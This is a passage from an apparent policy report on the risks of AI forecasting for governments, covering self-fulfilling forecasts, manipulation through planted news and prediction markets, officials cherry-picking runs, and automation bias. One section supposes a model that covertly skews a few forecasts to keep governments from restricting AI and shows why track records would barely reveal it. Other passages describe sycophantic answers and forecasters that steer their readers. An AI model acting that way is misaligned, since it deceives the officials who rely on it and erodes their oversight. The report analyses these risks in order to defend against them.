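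Such a circle can lead a headquarters to overestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 10%. It assumes that an officer would report a suspicious sign 90% of the time if an attack were coming and 30% of the time if not, so each report triples the odds, and two reports raise its estimate to 50%. But if its own instructions have put officers under pressure to report such signs, they might do so 95% of the time before an attack and 80% of the time in peace. Two reports would then justify an estimate of only about 14%.

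The KGB seems to have recognised part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes a meeting in August 1984 between KGB experts and their East German colleagues. The KGB was withholding its full list of indicators from field units, partly for secrecy and partly to "avoid boilerplate language". The visiting general, Lev Shapkin, also warned against being deceived by the large number of indicators. Jones interprets this as a fear that false warnings could trigger a Soviet first strike, but the note does not mention such a strike.

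Historians disagree about how dangerous RYaN was. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In May and August 1984, US intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board rejected this six years later, judging that the fear had been real and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Benjamin Fischer, in a study for the CIA (1997), also judged that the Soviet alert reflected genuine fears more than propaganda. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, rejects the view that 1983 was a "non crisis".

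In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles argues that RYaN could not have raised the alarm in 1983 because it was still a research project. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. The claimed link between RYaN and Able Archer rests largely on Gordievsky, who also said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (2024), Colom Piella reaches a similar conclusion from East German files and doubts that the system ever became fully operational.

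Miles and Colom Piella have the stronger case on RYaN's role in 1983, because they use records from the Soviet side, while the board relied on US intelligence and interviews with American and British officials. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and Soviet leaders could have been frightened even without a working computer. After reading the East German files, Fischer admitted having been too impressed by Gordievsky's documents, but still thought the fear of war was real on both sides. Fischer also found no sign that the KGB had given its indicators numerical weights, which seems to contradict the board's account of 40,000 weighted elements. The two accounts may describe different systems, since Gordievsky had reported a large model in the defence ministry that did use weights.

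Able Archer also shows how people can stop a forecast from fulfilling itself. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw this and advised against raising American readiness in return. A matching American alert would have given Soviet officers more of the signs they were looking for. In the model's terms, Perroots's advice kept b small. The board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that the Soviet Union might genuinely fear an attack.

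### Remedies

Secrecy reduces a forecast's influence but seldom removes it. Suppose b = 0.8, with 0.5 from the rival's reaction to the published number and 0.3 from the government's own preparations, which the rival can see. Keeping the forecast secret lowers b to 0.3, and with a = 0.05 the accurate forecast falls from 25% to about 7%. The remaining influence comes from the minister, the one person who has to read the forecast. Secrecy also does harm when publishing a warning would have prevented the event, for example by showing an attacker that it has lost the advantage of surprise.

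A government can instead ask for the chance of war if nobody acts on the forecast. That probability doesn't depend on how the minister reacts, which removes the circularity. As with sanctions, the question has to be causal rather than conditional. But if the minister acts on every forecast, the government never observes an outcome that could test the answer.

Scoring only unread forecasts deals with the lack of a test. Oesterheld and colleagues describe earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), who proposed making an AI predict worlds that its answer can't influence. In one version, a random draw decides whether each forecast stays sealed until the event is over. If it does, the forecaster receives a score. If someone reads it, the forecaster receives none. Let e be the chance that a forecast stays sealed and q₀ the chance of war when nobody reads it. The expected loss is

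e × [(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)].

Since p can't affect q₀, the forecaster does best by reporting p = q₀. Its influence on readers never earns it anything.

This method requires the government to leave some warnings unopened, so, like a policy lottery, it suits frequent, minor questions better than a possible invasion. It also yields little evidence about rare events. If one forecast in ten stays sealed and 5% of the events happen, the agency needs about 4,000 forecasts to collect 20 sealed ones that came true. Developers could still use the method in training. Sealing a forecast accomplishes nothing if another ministry asks the same model the same question and acts on the answer.

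The fullest answer is the whole response curve, which gives the chance of war after each possible forecast or, more usefully, after each likely reaction to it. In the straight-line example, the forecaster need only report that the chance of war is 5% after a forecast of zero and 85% after a forecast of 100%. A minister who saw only the accurate forecast of 25% would not know that most of the risk came from people's reactions. With the curve, the minister could look for ways to calm the rival, such as inviting observers to an exercise.

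A government that knows from the curve that publishing a forecast of zero would cut the risk to 5% may be tempted to publish zero. This might work once or twice, but when readers learn that the government picks its forecasts for their effect, they will stop believing them, and the curve will change. The curve is also hard to check, since each crisis tests only one point on it. If officials use the curve to decide what to publish or do, a forecaster that optimizes its score again has a reason to steer them, as in a decision market.

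### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. Because the measures work, the disease spreads less than predicted and the forecast looks wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people sometimes make a prediction so that they can prevent what it predicts, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of illness.

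Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance of war in each of 100 crises, which would be correct if the government did nothing. The government reinforces its border every time, and only ten wars follow. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than if it had forecast 50% every time. A competing system that forecast 10% in every crisis would have scored 0.09 on the same record. If the government switched to this system, it would stop reinforcing the border, and the next 100 crises would bring about 60 wars. The second system's score would then be 0.49, but the government would learn of its mistake only after about 50 additional wars.

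An alarmist forecaster could also have produced this record. If the risk had been 10% all along, a forecaster that said 60% would have produced the same 100 warnings, deployments and ten wars. Its supplier could claim that the warnings had prevented the other 50. The supplier of any forecaster whose warnings lead to action can make this claim, so officials shouldn't accept it without evidence.

One way to test whether the forecasts are accurate is to compare crises just below and just above the threshold at which the government acts. If it sends troops only when the forecast chance of war is 50% or more, an agency can compare crises forecast at 48% with those forecast at 52%. The danger should be nearly the same in both groups, but only the second got troops. If the forecasts are accurate and the troops work, war should follow in about half of the first group and far fewer of the second.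 If the forecasts are much too high, wars should be rare in both. The comparison needs dozens of crises close to the threshold, so it would work for border incidents or embassy evacuations but not for wars between great powers, which are too rare.

Retraining on the misleading record can make the forecaster worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change its environment, which then supplies the data for the next model. Suppose the first model warns of a 60% risk of war, and the government sends troops, which cut the risk to 10%. If the developer trains the next model on these outcomes, it learns that the same warning signs usually precede peace, so it forecasts a 10% risk. The troops stay at home, the risk returns to 60%, and the following model learns to warn again. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* calls this kind of repeated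 updating a "cat-and-mouse game". To avoid it, the agency has to record what the government did after each forecast and include this in the training data, so that the next model can learn that the warning signs preceded peace when troops were sent.

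## Who could distort a government's AI forecasts, and what limits them

An AI forecast can also be wrong because someone deliberately distorted it. Foreign states, traders, a government's own officials and the companies that sell forecasting systems all have reasons to push a probability up or down, and a model might have aims of its own. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers have measured the effects of planted news and of market trades, and prosecutors have charged a soldier with betting on a secret operation, but the concern that a model might skew forecasts to serve its own aims still rests on argument.

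### Planted information

A state preparing a surprise attack would like its target's AI forecasters to report a low risk of attack. A state that wants concessions might prefer them to report a high risk, and so might a company that sells weapons. Any of them could publish false material on the open web, which most AI forecasters search.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured how far this could move a forecast. Three forecasting systems, all built on small open models, answered 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, using a large news archive to which the researchers had added invented articles. When five of these articles pointed towards "yes", 74% of one system's forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. Only part of this movement came from the false content, since five balanced articles on the same subjects moved 30% of the forecasts above 50%. After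 subtracting the effect of balanced articles, the average forecast rose by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the system. In one case, the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%.

These forecasters were weak. On untouched news, the best of them had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 someone would have scored by answering 15% every time, which is how often the events happened. A leading system that reads hundreds of sources may be much harder to fool, but Lu and Zhang did not test one.

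Their results also suggest that a system's record on honest news is weak evidence of how it will handle dishonest news. The most accurate of the three systems had the largest shift in its forecasts, 22 points, compared with 18 for a version of the same model with a looser filter. The stricter filter kept only the articles that seemed most relevant, and the invented articles seemed very relevant, so they made up a larger share of what the system read.

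The agency's accuracy record may not reveal the manipulation. When the invented articles pointed towards "no", the most accurate system's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because most of the events did not happen and the system had been overestimating their likelihood. A state that wanted its target to feel safe before an attack would also push forecasts towards "no", which is usually the correct answer. The agency's record would therefore look normal or even improve until the attack came.

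Genuine news is the main obstacle to planting false reports, because in the experiment, false articles had more effect when they made up a larger share of what the system read. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cited 212 sources, and five false ones among them would probably have mattered little. The danger is greater where English-language coverage is thin, as in Myanmar. Whoever plants the reports also has to guess what the government will ask, but some questions are easy to predict, such as whether a neighbour will attack this year.

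An agency can make it even harder to distort a forecast with planted articles. The models gave an article the same weight regardless of which publisher's name it carried, so the agency has to verify sources before the model reads them. It can also have the model make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. In Lu and Zhang's tests, this improved one system's accuracy on untouched news and cut the effect of a single planted article from 13 points to about 3. But a median protects the forecast only while most of the articles are genuine, and with five planted articles the forecast still moved by 13 points. The agency can also forecast once from the open web and once from verified sources, and have an analyst investigate any large gap.

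False material could also reach a model through its training data. It would then affect every run, including on classified networks, where systems can't search the web. However, whoever planted it would have to act long before knowing which questions mattered, and it would compete with an enormous amount of other text. Lu and Zhang's experiment gives no evidence of how well this would work. It also shows only that the weakness exists, not that any state has exploited it.

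### Traders who move prices

Many AI forecasters rely heavily on market prices, so a trader can influence a forecast without tampering with the model or the news it reads. If a system gives the market price 80% of the weight in its forecast, a trader who moves the price by ten points moves the forecast by eight. Economists have long disagreed about whether such price changes last.

The optimistic view is that manipulators make prediction markets more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be close to a private target. If other traders know roughly what the manipulator wants, they allow for it. For example, if a ministry always pushes the price of "our policy will succeed" up by ten points, other traders subtract ten. The part of the manipulation they can't predict acts like random trading,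 which loses money to informed traders. The chance to win that money gives other traders a reason to become informed.

A standard model of this kind shows how the price can become more accurate. Let σᵥ be the standard deviation of the contract's true value and σᵤ the standard deviation of uninformed trading. If n traders know the true value, each expects a profit of

σᵥσᵤ / (√n × (n + 1)),

and the price leaves 1/(n + 1) of the original variance unexplained. Unpredictable manipulation raises σᵤ. If σᵤ grows fivefold, four informed traders can each earn as much as one did before. If the extra profit draws them in, the unexplained variance falls from a half to a fifth.

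Hanson and Oprea also ran a laboratory experiment on manipulation with David Porter in 2006. In much of the later literature, researchers expected manipulation to be short-lived. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that laboratory traders are typically students who bet on abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn. An earlier field test with racetrack bets found that the effect of manipulation vanished within about 20 minutes, but the researcher had cancelled the bets after about 12.

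Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a platform where users bet with a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. In 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up five points, pushed it down five points, or left it alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

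Other traders had little reason to correct the manipulated price, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. Someone who spends $2 to push a price from 50% to 55% pays about 52.5 cents on average for shares that are worth 50 cents if the original price was right. The expected loss is about ten cents, which is the most other traders can expect to make by correcting the price. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on the manipulator standing to lose enough to make research worthwhile for other traders.

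A push also lasts longer if other traders take the price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader whose own estimate is π sees the price p and adopts the belief

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is the weight on the price. If the trader's own estimate is 50% and someone pushes the price to 55%, a trader with λ = 0 sees an error of five points to profit from. With λ = 0.8, the trader's belief becomes 54% and the apparent error is only one point. AI systems that trade on forecasts copied from the price would make manipulation more durable in the same way.

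Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, markets with more traders than the median had undone 33% of the push, compared with 17% for the rest. Where Metaculus had the same question, giving traders an outside estimate, markets had undone 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere, though this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A smaller follow-up, in 110 markets where users could redeem the currency for dollars, found broadly similar results.

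The two sides are therefore less opposed than they seem, because the field experiment shows that the effects of small pushes in small markets last, while the theory concerns manipulators who put enough money at risk to be worth trading against. A market on a looming war may have far more money in it than any that Rasooly and Rozzi tested. Even in a market that large, the simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) suggest that very large traders can distort the price for a time. Older markets limited each trader to a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but Polymarket, the largest current platform, has no binding limit.

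### What it costs to move a price by ten points

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much money usually accompanies a price change. The table adds the cost of Rasooly and Rozzi's follow-up and converts every figure to the amount for a ten-point price change, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the size of the change.

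| Markets | Size of move | Money traded | For ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, redeemable currency (average) | 4 points | $15.72 | about $40 |
| Polymarket, least prominent fifth (median) | 5 points | $5,171 | about $10,000 |
| Polymarket, overall (median) | 5 points | $21,773 | about $44,000 |
| Polymarket, most prominent fifth (median) | 5 points | $56,927 | about $114,000 |

Moving a thin Polymarket market by ten points therefore takes about $10,000. This rough figure comes from ordinary trading, and pushing the price against the evidence could cost more because informed traders would bet against it. The estimates also leave out more than half of the contracts, for which Ibrahim and Zaki could not detect a reliable effect of trading on the price.

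However, the trader gets shares in exchange for the money. Suppose someone uses $44,000 to push a price from 50% to 60%, paying an average of 55 cents for shares worth 50 cents. Their expected loss is about $4,000, which a foreign ministry could easily afford to influence a rival's estimate of its intentions. But other traders could earn that $4,000 by correcting the price, so the push is less likely to last than a $2 push on Manifold.

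Trading volume is an imperfect guide to how well a market resists distortion. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found that most had many traders offering to buy and sell, but that in some thin or niche markets one to three accounts provided most of these offers. The paper also looked for accounts that traded with themselves or immediately reversed trades with each other, which adds volume but no information. Such trades made up about 1% of the total in the median market and 22% in the worst. The true shares may be higher, because the method can't detect more elaborate schemes.

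Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied how prices reach the news. In the least prominent fifth of markets, journalists quoted the odds within a week of only 0.55% of sharp price moves, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. They conclude that the prominent markets are the main concern, since moving an obscure price achieves little if nobody repeats it. That reasoning is weaker for AI forecasters, because a system that searches for its exact question may well find an obscure market that no journalist would quote.

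An AI forecaster can also see a prominent market price twice, once directly and once in an article that quotes it. If it treats the two as separate evidence, it gives the trader's bets extra weight. Journalists quoted a market's odds about a third more often than usual in the days after a sharp, one-sided move, although the same event may have caused both the trading and the coverage.

Averaging a week's prices would not protect an agency against price manipulation that lasts for months. Comparing prices on several platforms helps more, because a manipulator then has to move all of them or leave a visible gap. The agency can also rerun the forecast without any market price and investigate the difference.

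### Bets on military secrets

Some traders move a price because they know what is about to happen. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he helped plan and carry out the operation, bet about $33,034 on Polymarket and profited by about $409,881. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US commodities regulator had brought insider-trading charges over bets on events.

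These are allegations, and Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty (Gillison, *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, 2026). Prosecutors urged the judge to reject his request to dismiss the case (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). He was due to stand trial in New York in December (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026).

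A profit of that size implies that the bets cost, on average, about 7 cents for each dollar they paid out, so market prices put the chance of these events at around 7% shortly before US forces carried out the raid. An AI forecaster that followed the price would have given far too low a probability, and bets by someone who knew the plan would have made its forecast more accurate.

Other cases are less certain. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. Gillison reports that these accounts made $8 million in total and won 97.2% of their bets on average. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) describes a separate analysis, which found that suspected insiders had made $2.4 million on the Iran war with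 a 98% win rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried reports that new accounts made well-timed bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on 7 April, and that the White House warned its staff that month against trading on private information.

The win rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the Collective was looking for exceptionally successful accounts. If 1,000 people with no inside information each make one bet with a 20% chance of winning, about 200 will have a perfect record. The timing and size of the bets, and the choice of niche military markets, make luck a less likely explanation for many of the 152 accounts, but the Collective acknowledges that they don't rule it out. Its method also misses some suspects. It missed Van Dyke because he built up his position more slowly.

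Foreign intelligence agencies can find these bets in the same public record that researchers use. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a raid in the coming week at 5%. It then sees a new account bet heavily that a raid will happen, and believes that such bets appear before half of all raids but in only 2% of other weeks. The bet is 25 times as likely if a raid is coming, so the agency's estimate rises to 57%. The target of the raid could move its leader or put its air defences on alert. An AI forecaster that reads the market price would give a weaker version of the same warning to anyone who asked.

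When other traders copy a suspected insider's bet, they move the price further. Gillison reports that hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, a suspected insider bet on US military action, and then an automated account put $200,000 on the same outcome and another large trader put $100,000. Someone could therefore imitate an insider's betting to get copycats to help move the price. When the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market collapsed in 2003, critics similarly worried that terrorists would bet on false targets to distract attention from real ones, although the market would not have offered bets on the time or place of attacks.

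Leaked secrets can also mislead governments that already know them. Suppose an insider's bet raises the market price of "the United States will strike", and an AI forecaster uses that price. An analyst in an allied capital may then treat the forecast as independent support for what Washington has already said in private, even though both come from the same plan.

Polymarket says it monitors trading closely and has referred dozens of accounts to the authorities, including in the Maduro case. The Collective wants traders to prove their identity and platforms to withhold suspicious winnings during investigations, but considers these steps insufficient and calls for a ban on the riskiest markets. A ban would protect operations better than prosecutions, which come after the secret is out. It would also deprive AI forecasters of a market price that is often more accurate than their own research.

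### Officials and suppliers

People inside a government can distort a forecast more easily than any outsider, because they don't need to plant a false fact or spend money on trades. The easiest way is to choose the question. An honest forecaster might give a 60% chance that troops on a disputed border will exchange fire this year, a 12% chance that fighting there will kill at least 100 people, and a 3% chance of an invasion. A minister who wants a larger defence budget can quote the 60%, and one who opposes it can quote the 3%. Scoring the forecasts would not expose this selection, because all three could be perfectly calibrated.

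Officials can also rerun a question until they like the answer. Lu and Zhang ran one of their systems twice on the same questions with the same news. The two forecasts differed by six percentage points on average, and for about 12% of questions they fell on opposite sides of 50%, even though each forecast was the median of five attempts. This implies that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of about five points.

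Suppose an AI system's forecasts for some event average 45%, and an official needs at least 50% to win an argument. A single run has a 16% chance of giving 50% or more, but ten runs have an 82% chance of doing so at least once. At $8 a run, ten runs cost $80, and the highest forecast looks as authoritative as any other. A better system would vary less between runs, but the official could still reword the question or try a different model.

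Whoever writes the standing instructions has a broader influence. One of Lu and Zhang's systems used instructions to pay attention to base rates and discount speculation, and it also kept fewer articles. Its average forecast on untouched news was 39%, compared with 49% for the same model without these changes. The lower forecasts were more accurate in this case, but someone who wanted every risk to look ten points smaller could make a similar change, and readers of the forecasts would not see it.

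Suppliers can do something similar to rerunning by testing many versions of a system and advertising the best score. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on the same 100 questions, and all of them have a true average Brier score of 0.15. If luck moves each score by about 0.02, the best of the 20 will score about 0.11 on average. The company can truthfully advertise that score, but the system will average 0.15 when the government uses it. As with Rhombus Power's claims, the buyer needs to see the full list of forecasts.

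Reports of profits can be selective in the same way. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and another company's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. The essay accepts these claims, and they may well be true, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. A system can also profit by finding just a few badly priced bets among hundreds of markets, so its profits don't show that it would give a minister a good answer to one particular question.

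Political pressure on intelligence analysis is a current subject of dispute in the United States. On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products to be retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis reached the same conclusion. The agency released redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in white extremist radicalisation, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

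The agency says that the political influence came from the analysts, whose reports were not "independent of political consideration", and that withdrawing the reports restored objectivity. The opposing argument is that the withdrawal was itself political. The president appoints both the board and the CIA's director, and analysts who see colleagues' reports retracted may avoid conclusions that the White House would dislike. The agency's statement doesn't settle the dispute. In it, the agency identified only three of the 19 reports, and criticized their standards and independence without citing a prediction that proved false.

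Both sides of that dispute could find AI forecasters attractive. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that people may accept a precise number more readily from a machine than from a human expert, and may be slower to suspect the machine of bias. A machine has no career to protect, but officials still choose its questions, sources and instructions, and they can change any of these without having to persuade an analyst to sign the result.

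Keeping records makes this harder. An agency can log every question, run and version, and require anyone who quotes a forecast to give the median of all the runs. A separate office can settle the wording of each question before anyone sees an answer, and can also show ministers the forecasts for related questions, such as all three border forecasts. Suppliers can deposit their forecasts with the agency before the outcomes are known. None of this helps if the people applying the pressure also control the log, which is a reason to give a legislature's oversight committee or an inspector general access to it.

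### The model itself

A model may also slant its answers without being told to. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a chatbot asked for an opinion may at worst infer the user's own view from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. One plausible cause is that developers train models to give answers people rate highly, and people may rate answers higher when they agree with them.

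The essay describes opinions, not probabilities, and a system built for forecasting may be less affected than a general chatbot. But forecasting contests would not reveal the problem, because their questions, unlike many that a minister would ask, contain no hint of which answer the user wants. If a minister asks, "We are about to send troops to deter an attack. How likely is it to work?", the model can infer that the minister hopes to hear that it is likely.

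Officials can easily test whether a model's forecasts depend on the user's views. They ask the same question several times neutrally, several times as a supporter of the policy and several times as an opponent, keeping the facts the same. If supporters get an average of 65% and opponents get 45%, the model is responding to the user. Officials need to compare averages because single runs differ by several points even when the wording is identical.

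More seriously, a model might have aims of its own and forecast honestly except when a false answer would serve them. Unlike a forecaster that steers events to improve its score, this model would accept a slightly worse score in exchange for influence. Suppose training gave it, perhaps by accident, the aim of keeping governments from restricting AI. It could answer thousands of questions about elections and oil prices as well as it can, then understate the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster.

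A good track record would give almost no protection against a system that distorts only a few forecasts. If a system moves a forecast 20 percentage points away from the true chance, its expected Brier score on that question gets worse by 0.2², or 0.04. If it does this on five questions out of 1,000, its average score gets worse by only 0.0002, while luck moves that average by about 0.006, or 30 times as much. Even an auditor who had an honest forecast to compare with each suspicious one would need about 100 resolved questions to be reasonably sure that something was wrong, and no government has that many comparable decisions about war.

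This arithmetic shows only that such behaviour would be hard to detect. To carry out the strategy reliably, a model would need an aim that persisted from one conversation to the next. It would also have to distinguish a question that mattered from a test, choose the false answer that served its aim, and give an explanation that an analyst would accept. There is no known case of an AI forecaster doing this to a government, whereas anyone can check for sycophancy in an afternoon.

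Some defences work against both problems. If test questions look exactly like real ones, a model can't answer the real ones dishonestly without risking being caught in a test. An agency can also put each important question to models from different developers, which would expose a bias peculiar to one model but not one they all share.

The most direct defence is to hide who is asking and why. Without information about the minister's view, a model can't tailor its forecast to please the minister, and if it can't distinguish a cabinet decision from a student assignment, it has less opportunity to bias the answer. But forecasting a policy's effects often requires this information. An agency can ask the question with and without it. If the answers differ, an analyst has to work out whether the context gave the model useful evidence or biased its answer.

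## How officials respond to machine forecasts

Even an accurate forecast helps a government only if officials trust it about as much as it deserves. Officials can accept a forecast without checking it enough (automation bias) or reject it when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both errors, but very few of the participants were serving officials.

### How well officials judge probabilities

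An official who overrules a machine replaces its estimate with a human one. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured the quality of such estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, all attending courses at defence colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

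Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

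The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer to a question was "yes". Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such questions, the average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110%, when they should have totalled 100%. A minister who asks advisers only "Will they attack?" may therefore get a higher estimate of the risk than one who also asks "Will they hold back?"

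These were quick answers to a survey, and careful written assessments can be underconfident instead, as were the 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts in an earlier study that Friedman cites. The 0.280 score is also not comparable with an AI forecaster's score on different questions. But ministers in a crisis often rely on quick judgement, and one who feels 90% sure may dismiss an AI forecast of 60% as too cautious when it is closer to the truth.

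A little training helped. Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. That group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This is a real improvement for so little training, but the group would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

### Accepting bad advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion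 was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to how people learn about a technology. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little think they understand it but can't yet see its limits, and those who know a lot have learned when to check it.

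Changing an answer is not always a mistake, so the curve alone doesn't show who used the advice well. Another result supports the explanation, at least for people who had done badly during practice. When AI advice led them to switch from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, the switch was an improvement about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. The curve's fall at the top of the scale is based on data from fewer people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. If the pattern holds for officials, a ministry that gives all its staff a chatbot may move many of them from distrust to overconfidence before they learn its limits.

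The closest test of officials is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had probably used AI much more.

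Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates aversion. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, which suggests it includes rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice.

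### Abandoning a good forecaster

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term "algorithm aversion" to a 2015 study, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They may do so even when the algorithm is more accurate than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this partly to a wish for perfect predictions, and notes that ethical concerns strengthen the aversion when advice affects high-risk decisions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. It adds that experts in a subject are often more averse to algorithms than others are, which would matter in an intelligence agency.

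Probability forecasts are especially likely to provoke aversion, because even a perfect forecaster will often seem wrong. If it correctly gives 20 unrelated potential attacks an 8% chance each, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them happens. An official who remembers that attack and forgets the cases where nothing happened may start to disregard the system's forecasts, even though they were correct.

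A long run of success can lead officials to trust an AI forecaster too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Officials could come to trust a forecaster on hundreds of monthly questions, then extend that trust to a question about war in ten years, where nobody would notice its mistakes for a long time. They might trust it too much for years, until a disaster makes them trust it too little.

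Whole agencies can shift in this way too. According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, managers of intelligence analysts had banned or severely limited the use of generative AI, partly because they doubted that it added much to expert analysts' work. Two years later, the CIA's leaders were promising AI co-workers for every analyst.

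### People forecasting with machines

A forecaster can question an AI assistant at length, whereas advice about an aircraft takes seconds to accept or reject. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied such exchanges with 991 paid online participants, who estimated six quantities, such as the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea in a month. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

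Both assistants reduced average error, the good one by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. Yet the poor assistant's own forecasts were much worse. It overestimated the migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

A question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of computing power, largely explains why the poor assistant did so well. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and the poor assistant suggested much larger numbers, which happened to bring people closer to the answer. Without this question, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the trial still does not show why assistance helped. People may have benefited from thinking harder or from learning the right order of magnitude. The trial also had no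 group working without any AI.

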